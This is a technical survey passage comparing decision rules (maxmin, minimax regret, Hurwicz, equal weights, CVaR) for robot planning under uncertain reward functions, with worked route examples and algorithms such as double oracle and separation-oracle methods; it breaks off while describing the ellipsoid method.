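The literature credits maxmin, also called maximin, to the statistician Abraham Wald, and *Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* cites his 1950 work. Leonard Savage put forward minimax regret in 1951 to improve on maxmin, though Regan and Boutilier note that he suggested the rule without endorsing it. Giving every possibility equal weight is a much older idea, which writers on decisions usually name after Laplace. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that needs no prior and scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best values. Under this rule, the robot in the example takes the short route unless the worst value gets more than 80% of the weight.

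Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy. In these "games", the player chooses a row of a table, nature determines the column, and nature has no interest in the outcome. Here each row is a route and each column is a possible reward function. The version that Milnor published in 1954 has ten axioms. All four rules satisfy six of them, such as the requirement that an option which is better in every column must rank higher. The other four axioms separate the rules:

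| Axiom | Maxmin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option doesn't reorder the old ones | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding a constant to one column changes nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating a column changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A coin toss between two equally good options is no worse than either | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No rule can satisfy all ten axioms. The equal-weight average is the only rule that satisfies these five: the first two in the table, a complete ranking, indifference to labels, and the requirement about options that are better in every column. But it violates the axiom about repeated columns.

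Each failure can change the robot's route. For maxmin, take just two possible rewards, u = −0.5 and u = 0, and suppose that under u = 0 the target is also worth 1 less than expected. Neither route can avoid that loss. But the long route's worst value is now −2.2 and the short route's is −1.4, so the maxmin robot switches to the short route. The regrets are still 0.8 and 0.2. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of a related effect: shifting the feature counts of every route by the same vector can change the worst-case choice, because the shift adds a different amount under each reward.)

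To illustrate minimax regret, suppose a third route opens, with 2 dirt cells and 3 ice cells. The weight of ice also lies between −0.5 and 0, so this route is worth between −1.7 and −0.2.

| Route | Largest regret before the ice route opens | Largest regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Short | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ice | | 1.3 |

Adding an ice route makes a robot that picks one route by minimax regret switch from the short route to the long one, even though it doesn't take the ice route. The reason is that if ice is harmless and the other terrain isn't, the short route's reward is 1.2 below the best available. The long route still has the best worst case, and the short route still has the best average. If the robot can randomise, adding the ice route has a different effect. The robot then takes the short route 52% of the time and the ice route 48% of the time, and drops the long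 route.

Herman Chernoff considered this dependence on the menu a serious flaw in 1954. Comparing options two at a time restores the short route in this example, but it can fail to produce a winner in others. If three routes are worth (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10) under three possible rewards, each route beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. A defender of regret can answer that the menu is relevant because a loss that nobody could have avoided shouldn't count against a policy. This answer is reasonable when the map is fixed, but less convincing when a robot changes its route on the near side of town because someone opened a bridge that it won't use.

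Equal weights have the flaw that listing the possibilities in more detail can change the choice. With harmless (u = 0) and harmful (u = −0.5) as the two cases, the short route averages −0.9. If "harmful" is split into five cases, for terrain that is too hot, too soft, too steep, corrosive or sticky, all with u = −0.5, the average falls to −1.23 and the robot takes the long route without any new information. As Maskin (1979) remarks, there are many ways to describe nature, so many lists of states could apply to the same world. CVaR with equal weights has the same problem, and for small q it also shares maxmin's sensitivity to a constant added to one column. A prior based on evidence avoids the problem of repeated columns, because splitting a case also splits its probability.

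Hurwicz's rule can score a random choice between two paths below either path, even though the choice always selects one of them. In the earlier fork, one path has a penalty of 10 and the other has none. With a weight of 1/4 on the worst value and 3/4 on the best, each path scores −2.5. A fair coin flip between them scores −5, because its expected value is −5 whichever path has the penalty.

### The expert's two routes

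The same rules give different answers for the two routes of Huang and colleagues. The expert's top route is worth 100 under a reward w₁ and 70 under a reward w₂, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both.

Maxmin selects the bottom route. The largest regret is 20 for the top route and 10 for the bottom route, so a robot that minimises its largest regret without a coin also takes the bottom route. If the robot uses a coin that selects the top route with probability p, its expected regret is 10(1 − p) under w₁ and 20p under w₂. Both equal 6.67 at p = 1/3.

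On average, the top route is better only if w₁ has a probability above 2/3. If w₁ and w₂ are equally likely, the top route averages 85. CVaR needs a little more care, because with only two possible values the worst 75% of cases has to include part of a case. Brown and colleagues handle this with the formula

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) ).

For the top route with α = 0.25, the best σ is 100, which gives 100 − 15/0.75 = 80, the average of all the 70s and half of the 100s. The bottom route still gives 90.

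Apprenticeship learning in the form that Syed and Schapire gave it maximises the worst-case margin over the expert:

max over μ of [ min over w of ( w·μ − w·μ_E ) ].

The top route has a margin of 0 under both rewards. The bottom route has a margin of −10 under w₁ and +20 under w₂, so its worst margin is −10 and the method returns the top route. The gain of 20 doesn't affect the choice because the method protects against doing worse than the expert, not against a low total. It compares each route with one fixed policy, the expert's, whereas decision regret compares it with the best policy for each reward.

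Whether the apprentice is wrong depends on what the expert knew. Huang and colleagues set the expert's allowance ε to 25. Both rewards are then in the consistent set, which does not record how well each fits the demonstration, so maxmin treats them alike. But an expert who knows the reward is more likely to take the top route if w₁ is true. Suppose the two rewards start out equally likely and the expert picks each route with probability proportional to e^(0.1 × value). Seeing the expert take the top route then raises the probability of w₁ to 86% and the top route's average value to 95.8. A robot that maximises expected value would follow the expert.

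The choice of criterion can matter a lot only if ε is large or the map is new. On the expert's own map, their policy is within ε of the best policy under every consistent reward, so its worst value is within ε of the maxmin value and its regret is at most ε. If the expert is perfect, copying them satisfies both criteria.

### Is maxmin too cautious?

Brown and colleagues describe a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it could be lava. In their view, a car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner has little to lose from an unfamiliar floor pattern. They argue that even in dangerous settings, planning only for improbable outcomes can produce a car that never merges onto a busy highway.

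In the route example, if the lower bound on u is −0.401, the short route's worst value is −1.202. A maxmin robot then gives up a possible gain of 0.8 to avoid a possible loss of 0.002.

Defenders of maxmin can reply that the lower bound on reward should reflect the stakes. If an unfamiliar floor pattern has a reward of at worst −0.1 per cell, a maxmin robot crosses it. This works when someone knows that the robot will meet only floor patterns, but not when the new terrain could be either carpet or lava. The bound then has to cover lava, and maxmin can't take into account that carpet is more common indoors.

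A better reply is that making many trips across the same terrain doesn't justify using an average, because u is the same on every trip. A robot that has misjudged lava will repeat the error each time. Errors cancel out only across many different new terrains, and only if none of them destroys the robot first.

The pot of gold objection is harder to answer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede it as a limitation of their own risk-averse planner. If the upper limit on u rises from 0 to 5, the short route could be worth as much as 9.6. The maxmin robot still takes the long route, because maxmin ignores the upper limit. Under a uniform prior the short route now averages 4.1, and CVaR selects it when q exceeds 3.6%. The long route's largest regret rises to 10.8, so a robot that minimises its largest regret by randomising between the routes takes the short one 98% of the time. Making maxmin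 respond to the upper limit would turn it into a different rule. The robot could settle the matter by asking the designer what the shiny terrain is, but only if the designer is available and the robot has time to wait.

Brown and colleagues' own remedy is to maximise a blend,

λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

with λ set by the user. In the route example with the worst 5% of cases, the robot takes the short route once λ is above 0.37. They tested the blend on a factory machine that ages through four stages. At each stage the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but with a growing chance of a very high cost as the machine ages. The program drew 2,000 cost functions from the prior and looked at the worst 1%. Maximising the average gave a policy that never replaces anything. Maximising CVaR alone gave one that sometimes replaces parts in the second and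 third stages and always does in the fourth. In between, a small sacrifice in expected value bought a large improvement in the worst cases. The prior was one that they wrote down themselves, so the experiment demonstrates the trade-off and can't show that the distribution suits any real factory.

The other test is closer to the problem of unseen terrain. A demonstrator crosses white cells and avoids red ones, which doesn't show how bad red is. The robot then starts in a corner the demonstration didn't cover, where the shortest way out crosses red. When the program maximised CVaR over the worst 5% of rewards, the robot took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also have negative reward and a long walk over them could be worse. When the program instead maximised CVaR of the margin over the demonstrator, the robot avoided red entirely. So more caution doesn't always keep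 a robot off unfamiliar ground, and the choice of what to measure can matter as much as the degree of caution.

### What regret needs to know

Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it penalises a policy under a given reward only if another policy would have done better under that reward. Its guarantee is also easy to explain to a user. If the largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever reward in the set is true. Maxmin instead guarantees a minimum total reward, which may be low either because the policy is poor or because every policy does badly under the worst reward.

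Chernoff doubted that differences in value measure regret. For example, falling from 11 to 9 may not be as bad as falling from 5 to 3. This objection is much weaker if we have already accepted that rewards add up along a path, because equal differences then count equally by assumption. If a shortfall of 2 is worse for a robot with a low battery, the reward function should include the battery level.

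In practice, minimising regret is also difficult because it needs a credible upper bound on u as well as a lower one. If u lies between −1 and 1, the range that Huang and colleagues use, the long route's largest regret is 2.8 and the short route's is 1.2, so a robot that minimises regret drives over the unseen terrain. If u can't exceed 0, the long route's largest regret falls to 0.8 and the robot takes that route instead. Nothing in the data favours 1 over 0 as the upper limit. A high upper limit can make a robot that minimises regret reckless, much as a very low lower limit makes one that uses maxmin too cautious, and both limits are guesses for terrain that nobody has seen. The robot's designer may at least have a reason to say that new terrain is never better than the best familiar terrain.

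### Where a prior could come from

The average and CVaR avoid these extremes by weighting the possibilities, which requires probabilities. The economist Frank Knight held that numerical probabilities don't apply when the decision-maker doesn't know the relevant frequencies. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, reports that many have doubted whether Knight's distinction makes any difference to behaviour. Unseen terrain is clearly the kind of case Knight had in mind. Demonstrations without lava don't change the prior on lava's reward weight, so the final estimate is still the designer's initial guess, but it misleadingly appears to have statistical support.

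Savage's answer was that choices reveal probabilities anyway. If lava's weight is either 0 or −0.5, someone who takes the short route to get the best average reward is acting as if the chance of −0.5 is at most 80%. Asking whether 80% sounds right may be easier than defending a bound, though the assumption could still be wrong once it is explicit.

The assumption can also be based partly on data. Brown and colleagues suggest learning the prior from earlier tasks or historical records. No record contains the terrain that is new today, but a company with many robots could log what happened each time one of them met a terrain for the first time. If 10 of 50 such terrains gave a reward of −0.5 per cell and the rest gave 0, the average of u is −0.1 and the short route averages −0.6. A robot that averages only over the worst 10% would still go around, because all of those cases are bad, and would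 switch to the short route only once q exceeded 25%. If drivers steered the robots away from anything that looked dangerous, the log would also be missing the terrains most like lava.

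## Fixing the zero point and the scope of the worst case

A maxmin planner needs two more settings, both easy to overlook when writing the program. The zero point is the behaviour that counts as worth 0 under every candidate reward. The scope of the worst case is whether the opponent must keep to a single reward for the whole policy, for one path or for one step. Changing either setting can change which route the planner chooses.

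### A shift that reverses the choice

Suppose a robot can take a gravel path or a sand path of the same length. Gravel has the feature vector (1, 0) and sand has (0, 1). The robot considers reward A, with weights (5, 1), and reward B, with weights (3, 4), equally likely. Subtracting sand's vector from both paths changes gravel to (1, −1) and sand to (0, 0).

| | Under A | Under B | Average | Worst |
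|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sand | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Gravel, shifted | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Sand, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, gravel is better by 1.5 both before and after the shift. Gravel also has the better worst case before the shift, but sand has it afterwards, because the shift lowers the reward of both paths by 1 under A and by 4 under B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this two-action case in the appendix to their paper. Once one action's features are all zero, a worst-case planner picks that action unless the other is better under every sampled weight vector. They call this clearly undesirable because the zero point of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary.

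More evidence of the same kind doesn't fix the zero point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all features in the training environment by a constant vector leaves their posterior over rewards unchanged, but the planner that uses this posterior depends on the zero point.

Human comparisons also leave the zero point undetermined, because they reveal only differences in reward. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) discusses this problem for reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the preferences, so taking the minimum over several such models is meaningless. The paper's remedy is a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each compared pair, which pulls the scores towards a common centre. If we exactly centre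 rewards A and B from the gravel and sand example, gravel's worst value is −0.5 and sand's is −2.

Shifting the rewards can change even which policy has the best average, unless all runs have the same length, as they do in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model. In the six-cell grid the run ends at the target, so adding 4 to the reward of every state adds 10.8 to the score of the direct route and 16.4 to that of the longer detour. The detour then scores higher than the direct route even if lava is harmless, and standing still forever scores higher than both.

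### Three reference points

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point. For each sampled weight vector w_i they subtract a number c_i from the value of every path, and they consider three ways to choose it:

- the value of the initial state, so that staying put is worth 0 under every reward;
- the value of the training feature counts, meaning the behaviour that the proxy reward produced in the training environment;
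- the log normaliser, c_i = log ∫ exp(w_i·φ(ξ)) dξ, where the integral runs over all paths ξ.

The choice matters even with three options and two candidate rewards, C and D. Suppose the familiar route has exactly the training feature counts. The last four columns give each option's worst value.

| | Under C | Under D | No reference | Initial state | Training counts | Log normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
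| Stay | 1 | 4 | 1 | **0** | −5 | −5.13 |
| Familiar route | 6 | 1 | 1 | −3 | **0** | −3.35 |
| New route | 4 | 3 | **3** | −1 | −2 | **−2.13** |

With the initial state as reference, the robot stays where it is unless some route is better under every reward than staying. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as an advantage, since the robot stops when it knows little. They object to the same behaviour in the two-action case, but here somebody has chosen the default on purpose. The disadvantage is that the robot does very little. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares two cautious planners, one that subtracts the variance of a state's reward and one that uses the worst sampled reward. In the trajectories it shows, both kept the robot close to its starting point because the penalty for uncertainty outweighed the small reward for moving.

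With training counts as the reference, the robot falls back on what it did in training. Brown and colleagues maximise an objective of the same form, the margin over a demonstrator, in one version of their method. They estimate the demonstrator's feature counts by averaging the discounted features of the recorded trajectories. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), adds that the robot doesn't have to imitate everything under this reference. It can visit a state more or less often than the demonstrator did where it is confident that the state is good or bad, and it imitates where the weights remain uncertain.

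Subtracting the log normaliser c_i from a path's score gives the log of that path's probability under a maximum-entropy model. In the table, the new route's probability is at least 12% under both rewards, while the familiar route's falls to 3.5% under D. With a finite number *n* of paths, c_i lies between the value of the best path and that value plus log *n*, so using c_i as the reference is close to using decision regret when values differ by much more than log *n*. Unlike regret, this method also depends on the number of good paths.

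In an internal comparison before their main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the training counts worked best as the reference. They attribute this to the similarity of their maps. Even with lava present, the robot could usually find a path like those available in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. If every route on a map crosses unfamiliar terrain, the training behaviour may be unavailable, which makes this reference much less appealing.

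Later work on learning from comparisons also subtracts a reference. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose the policy that solves

max over π of min over r of ( J(π; r) − E[r(τ)] ),

where J is the policy's expected reward and τ is a path drawn from a fixed reference distribution. Any reference distribution is allowed, but they recommend the one that supplied one of the two paths in each comparison. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still measures values against a reference policy in its error analysis.

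### The reward that is zero everywhere

The consistent set that Huang and colleagues build from an expert has a related weakness. They do not report it, but it follows from their definition. If w = 0, their condition w·μ_E ≥ w·μ − ε becomes 0 ≥ −ε, which is true whatever the expert did. The set therefore contains w = 0 unless some other condition excludes it. When it does contain w = 0, no policy has a worst-case value above 0, because every policy is worth 0 under that reward. A policy that collects no features is worth 0 under every reward, so if one exists, it is a maxmin policy.

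A robot starts in a garage with no features and can either park there or drive to a target. On the training map the road has two dirt cells, and a perfect expert drives. With dirt weight d and target weight g, both between −1 and 1, and no discounting, the expert's choice implies 2d + g ≥ 0. On the new map the road has four dirt cells. If d = −0.5 and g = 1, driving is worth −1 and parking is worth 0, so the maxmin robot parks. More experts who drive could rule out this reward, but they could never rule out w = 0, where both weights are zero, so the worst case for driving could at best tie with parking.

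Even without a garage, allowing w = 0 makes maxmin less useful for distinguishing good policies. Shrinking a consistent reward towards zero gives another consistent reward, a property Huang and colleagues use in a proof about approximate solvers. On Alice's lava-free map, suppose the set consists of her true weights multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. The direct route is worth 6.2 under her true weights and the detour is worth 2.312, but both have a worst case of 0.

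Several extra conditions help:

- **A fixed goal reward.** This excludes w = 0, but the goal must also be worth more than the trip could cost. In the garage example, the robot drives if g is fixed at 10, since four dirt cells cost at most 4. If g is fixed at 1, it still parks.
- **Normalised weights.** Requiring the absolute weights to sum to 1 excludes w = 0. But if ε is large enough for both w and −w to be consistent, every policy is worth 0 or less under one of them, and the ceiling returns.
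- **A requirement to reach the goal.** The robot can no longer park, so it compares routes by their worst costs. Routes that are never worth less than 0 still tie if w = 0 remains in the set.

Subtracting a reference isn't enough if w = 0 is in the set. No policy then has a worst-case margin above 0, and the reference policy has a margin of exactly 0, so copying the reference is a maxmin solution wherever the map allows it.

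Huang and colleagues use a gridworld in which the target has a reward of 10. They keep only maps on which value iteration, a standard MDP solver, can bring the agent to the target for every reward in the consistent set. This filter makes most sense if the agent treats the 10 as fixed, because under w = 0 reaching the target is no better than anything else. But they don't state whether the target's weight is a constant or one of the unknown weights, so anyone who repeats the experiment has to decide.

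### Regret and the zero point

Decision regret needs no separate reference point, since a constant added to every policy's value under one reward cancels. In the first example, gravel's largest regret is 1 and sand's is 4, with or without the shift. (When runs differ in length, a bonus for every step doesn't cancel, for regret or for anything else.)

The zero reward is also harmless under regret, since every policy has a regret of 0 under it and worst-case regret depends only on the other rewards. Lazzati and Metelli work with rewards between 0 and 1. When the only evidence is a near-optimal expert, the zero reward fits that evidence, so every policy has a worst-case value of exactly 0. Maxmin would then rank all policies equally, but decision regret, which they use as their loss for planning, can still distinguish between policies.

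But regret depends on the scale of each reward. Multiplying B's weights by 10 doesn't change which path is better under B, but it raises gravel's largest regret from 1 to 10 while sand's stays at 4, so a robot that picks one path by minimax regret switches to sand. Adding a scaled copy of a reward to the set can cause this problem only if the copy is larger than the original. This is another reason to bound the rewards, which Lazzati and Metelli call necessary.

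### One reward for the whole path or a new one at each step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two scopes. In one, a single sampled reward applies to the whole path:

max over ξ of min over w of w·φ(ξ).

In the other, the planner takes the worst reward separately for each state on the path:

max over ξ of the sum over t of [ min over w of w·φ(s_t) ].

The difference matters when the evidence links several weights. Suppose two sensors both responded to mud in training, which establishes only that their weights lie between −1 and 0 and sum to −1. On the new map, shale triggers only the left sensor and clay only the right one. A path over one cell of each has a total reward of −1 whatever the individual weights are. A step-by-step planner gives the left sensor the full weight on shale and the right sensor the full weight on clay, so it calculates a total of −2, which no consistent pair of weights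 can produce. If a known detour has a reward of −1.5, the step-by-step planner takes the detour and the path-wide planner doesn't.

If each weight can vary independently between a lower and an upper limit and no feature is negative, the two scopes agree, because the worst reward has every weight at its lower limit. The choice between them makes no difference when lava is the only unseen terrain and all other weights are known.

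Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove a general version of the shale and clay result. Choosing the worst case separately at each step solves the problem for the smallest set of reward functions that contains the original set and lets each state's reward vary independently. That set can be much larger. Suppose the true reward function lies within a Euclidean distance α of a known one, and a path visits 100 different states once each, without discounting. If the opponent chooses one worst case for the whole path, it lowers each state's reward by α/10, for a total loss of 10α. If it can lower the reward by α in every state, the total loss is 100α.

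They also tested both kinds of set on a small tabular problem, with 1,000 reward functions drawn from a correlated normal distribution. The linked set gave better results over the worst 5% of draws and was less sensitive to a wrong α. The correlation in the test rewards probably favoured the linked set.

A still wider scope uses a single worst-case reward for the whole policy, including its random choices. Huang and colleagues use this scope and call the per-step and per-path versions "maybe too pessimistically" cautious. At the earlier fork between lava and ice, choosing by fair coin keeps its worst-case value of −5 under this scope, but is worth −10 if the worst case is chosen after the toss.

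But the step-by-step version was "substantially more robust" in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' internal comparison, and the choice between step-by-step and path-wide planning made a bigger difference than the reference point. They hypothesize that this is due to approximate inference, because the planner had only a limited number of reward samples from the posterior. A step-by-step planner can use a different sample to find a low weight for each terrain, while a path-wide planner needs a single sample with low weights for every terrain.

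The gap can be large. Suppose a path crosses three unseen terrains, and each sample independently gives each terrain a low weight with probability 0.2. With 20 samples, there is a 97% chance that each terrain gets a low weight at least once, though not necessarily in the same sample. The chance that at least one sample gives all three terrains low weights is 15%, and raising that to 98% takes about 500 samples. The step-by-step minimum therefore compensates for a small sample, and the case for it weakens as the sample grows. The false cost of 2 in the shale and clay example remains no matter how many samples the planner draws.

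## Computing a maxmin policy exactly

The work needed to compute a maxmin policy depends mainly on whether the opponent's choice of one weight restricts its choice of the others. If it doesn't, one run of an ordinary planner is enough.

### A box

Suppose each weight w_j has its own lower limit l_j, and let l be the vector of these limits. Then:

1. For every w in the box, w·μ ≥ l·μ, because w_j ≥ l_j and no feature count μ_j is negative.
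2. Since l is itself in the box, the worst-case value of a policy is exactly l·μ, so the maxmin policy is the best policy for the known reward l·φ(s).

The upper limits don't affect the maxmin policy, and the robot doesn't need to randomize. Gadot and colleagues give the same result in another form. If the reward of each action in each state lies within its own distance α(s,a) of a known value, the worst-case reward is that value minus α(s,a) at every visit.

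This shortcut is easy to overlook. Regan and Boutilier's random test problems have separate bounds for every state and action, so the reward set is a box. They computed the maxmin policy with a variant of the double oracle method (described below), but one planning run with every reward at its lower bound would have given the same value.

The proof fails if a count can be negative. Suppose a slope feature is +1 uphill and −1 downhill, and its weight lies between −3 and −1. The worst weight for a downhill path is −1, which makes each cell worth 1. A planner that used the lower limit, −3, would give each cell a value of 3. Huang and colleagues rule this out by requiring every feature to lie between 0 and 1.

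The proof also works for sets other than boxes, as long as the set contains one vector that is at least as low as every other vector in every coordinate. We can check this by finding the minimum of each weight separately and testing whether the vector of these minima is in the set. The weights of the two mud sensors fail this test because each can be as low as −1, but they must sum to −1. A planner that used the minima anyway would still compute a lower bound on its policy's value.

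Even when the test fails, the product structure allows the program to start by setting the weight of unseen terrain to its lower limit. It then has to solve a game only over the weights of known terrain that restrict each other. If no known weights restrict each other, one planning run gives the exact answer and an obvious baseline for experiments.

### A list of inequalities

Even when the weights restrict each other, we may be able to write the restrictions as inequalities Cw ≤ d, with one row of C and one entry of d for each. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that duality then reduces the maxmin problem to a single linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints.

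To derive it, fix a policy with feature counts μ. The opponent minimises w·μ over all w with Cw ≤ d. Multiply each inequality by a number y_i ≥ 0 and add them up, which gives y·Cw ≤ d·y. If the multipliers satisfy Cᵀy = −μ, the left side equals −w·μ, so

w·μ ≥ −d·y for every w in the set.

Each such y therefore certifies a value that the policy can't fall below. As long as the set is bounded and not empty, linear programming duality guarantees that the best certificate equals the true minimum. We can therefore replace the opponent's minimisation with a search for the best certificate, and both searches then maximise the same quantity:

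- maximise −d·y
- subject to Cᵀy = −μ and y ≥ 0,
- μ = Σ f(s,a) φ(s), summed over all states and actions,
- Σ_a f(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) f(s,a) for every state s′, and f ≥ 0.

Here p₀ is the distribution over starting states and P gives the transition probabilities. The last line is the flow condition on visitation frequencies. We get the policy from f by the division described earlier. The policy can choose any action in states that the robot never reaches.

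For example, suppose a robot can cross one cell of lava, cross one cell of ice, or take a detour worth −6, with no discounting. The weights a of lava and b of ice are at most 0, and a + b ≥ −10. If the robot takes the lava path with probability p and the ice path otherwise, its counts are (p, 1 − p). With y₃ as the multiplier for the limit on the sum, Cᵀy = −μ requires y₃ to be at least p and at least 1 − p. The objective is −10y₃, so the best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees a value of −5. This is better than −6, so the robot chooses between lava and ice with equal probability and never takes the detour. If a and b could each fall to −10 independently, both risky paths and every mixture of them would have a worst case of −10, and the robot would take the detour.

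When the possible rewards form a box, a planner can find one policy that is best from every starting state. Linked rewards can make this impossible, as Grand-Clément shows with two states and one unknown number t between 0 and 1. In the first state, the best action gives 1 − t. In the second, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2t − 1. Only the first step counts. A robot that starts in the second state should play safe, because the risky action could lose it 1. A robot that is equally likely to start in either state should take the risky action half the time in the second state. As t rises, its gains in the second state offset its losses in the first, so it is guaranteed 0.25 on average, while always playing safe guarantees only 0. A planner who changes where the robot starts therefore has to solve the program again.

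The program is simpler if the possible rewards form a short list w₁, …, w_n, such as samples from a posterior. It then maximises a number z subject to the flow condition and z ≤ w_i·μ for each *i*.

A reward set with a curved boundary requires a convex program instead of a linear one. Gadot and colleagues prove that when the reward function is within Euclidean distance α of a known one, the worst case lowers a policy's value by α‖f‖, where ‖f‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared visitation frequencies. This penalty favours policies that spread out their visits. The earlier path through 100 states loses 10α, but flipping a fair coin to choose between two such paths that share no states loses only 7.07α.

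### When the list is too long

In McMahan and colleagues' laser tag example, each sensor placement gives a cost vector, which lists the cost of every action in every cell. If the adversary chooses two sensor positions from 100, there are 4,950 cost vectors. On the finest map in their experiments, 32 cost vectors took up about 236 MB of memory, so 4,950 would take about 36 GB.

Their double oracle method avoids listing them all. It needs two routines, or oracles. One returns the best policy for a given reward, which an MDP solver already does. The other returns the worst reward for a given mixture of policies. In terms of rewards instead of costs, the method works as follows:

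1. Start with a short list of policies and a short list of rewards, with one entry in each.
2. Solve the game in which both players may use only their lists. This gives a mixture of policies and a mixture of rewards.
3. Find the best of all policies against the average of the reward mixture. Its value is an upper bound on the maxmin value, because no policy does better against this mixture.
4. Find the worst of all rewards for the mixture of policies. The resulting value is a lower bound, because the mixture guarantees at least that much.
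5. Stop if the two bounds are close enough. Otherwise add the new policy and the new reward to the lists and return to step 2.

On the fork between lava, ice and a detour, this takes three rounds if the lists start with the lava path and the reward (a, b) = (−10, 0):

| Round | Robot's mixture | Opponent's mixture | Upper bound | Lower bound | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lava | (−10, 0) | 0 | −10 | Ice path |
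| 2 | Ice | (−10, 0) | 0 | −10 | Reward (0, −10) |
| 3 | Fair coin | Fair coin | −5 | −5 | Nothing |

The detour never enters the list. McMahan and colleagues expected the same on real maps, where most possible paths wander or loop and are never a best reply. The method must stop because there are finitely many deterministic policies and cost vectors. In the worst case it adds all of them and takes longer than solving the full linear program at once. But stopping early still gives a policy with a known guarantee and a limit on how much better any other policy could do.

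They tested the method on a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, divided into grids of different resolutions. The robot could move in 16 directions. The penalty for being seen was between 10 and 20, depending on the distance to the sensor, compared with about 1 for moving to an adjacent cell.

| Grid | Sensor placements | Full linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
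| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | Not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

The third row suggests a speed-up of more than 400 times, but the linear programming software was running low on memory (the 2003 computer had 512 MB). The double oracle times also leave out the overhead of calling that software. On the smallest grid, where memory was less of a problem, the speed-ups are about 30 and 12 times. Much of the advantage comes from the planner. For a fixed cost vector, the robot's problem is a shortest-path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm solves much faster than general linear programming. Planning still took at least 90% of the running time, so a faster planner would speed up the whole method almost in proportion.

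### A set known only through an expert

When the evidence is an expert's demonstration, Huang and colleagues use separation oracles instead of listing the conditions that the demonstration imposes. A separation oracle for a convex set is a routine that takes a point and either confirms that the point is in the set or returns an inequality that holds everywhere in the set but fails at that point.

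For the consistent reward set, one call to the MDP solver is enough. Given candidate weights w′, the oracle computes the best policy for them on the expert's map, with feature counts μ′. If that policy beats the expert's by more than ε under w′, the oracle rejects w′ and returns

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ′ − ε,

which every consistent w satisfies. Take Alice's map without lava, with the target's weight fixed at 10 and a perfect expert who drives straight to it. If the candidate weight for dirt is 2, the best policy is to stand on dirt forever, which is worth 20, while the expert's route is worth 11.9. The returned inequality is 1.9d + 8.1 ≥ 10d, which gives the earlier upper limit of 1 on the weight of dirt, d. This single query rules out every weight above the limit, including ones that the program never tries.

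The agent's side is harder, because the MDP solver can find the best point of the polytope of achievable feature counts but can't directly check whether a given point belongs to it. In 1981 Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved that a program can maximise any linear function over a polytope in polynomial time if and only if it can separate points from that polytope in polynomial time. To test a point μ, the program searches for weights under which μ would be worth more than the best achievable policy. If it finds any, no policy can achieve μ.

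Suppose we want to check whether a policy in the six-cell grid can have a target count of 0.81 and a lava count of 0, which would mean reaching the target in two steps without touching lava. With weights of 10 for the target, −10 for lava and 0 for everything else, these counts would be worth 8.1. The MDP solver finds that the best policy for these weights is the detour, which is worth 6.56. No policy can therefore achieve these counts, and the inequality "10 × target count − 10 × lava count ≤ 6.56" separates this point from the polytope.

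The full problem is to maximise z subject to μ being achievable and z ≤ w·μ for every consistent w. Huang and colleagues build an oracle for this problem from the other two. Given a pair (μ, z), the oracle first tests whether μ is achievable. If so, it finds the consistent weights w* that make μ worth least. It accepts the pair if z ≤ w*·μ and otherwise returns that inequality.

By their Theorem 1, a polynomial-time algorithm computes the maxmin policy for any MDP whose reward is missing, provided there is a polynomial-time separation oracle for the consistent reward set and an exact polynomial-time MDP solver.

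The optimisation returns the best feature counts μ*, but not a policy that achieves them. To find one, the program runs the separation test on μ* again and records every weight vector that the test passes to the MDP solver, along with the policy that the solver returns. Since the test accepts μ*, these vectors were enough to show that nothing separates μ* from the polytope, so μ* must be a weighted average of the recorded policies' feature counts. A small linear program finds the averaging weights p_i, and the robot follows policy *i* with probability p_i. With *k* features, the mixture needs at most k + 1 of the recorded policies.

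### Polynomial but slow

The theorem relies on the ellipsoid method, which encloses the region that may contain the solution in an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and passes the ellipsoid's centre to the separation oracle. If the centre is infeasible, the oracle returns an inequality that cuts away at least half of the ellipsoid. If it is feasible, the method instead cuts away every point with a lower objective. In both cases, the method then encloses the remaining region in a new ellipsoid and repeats.

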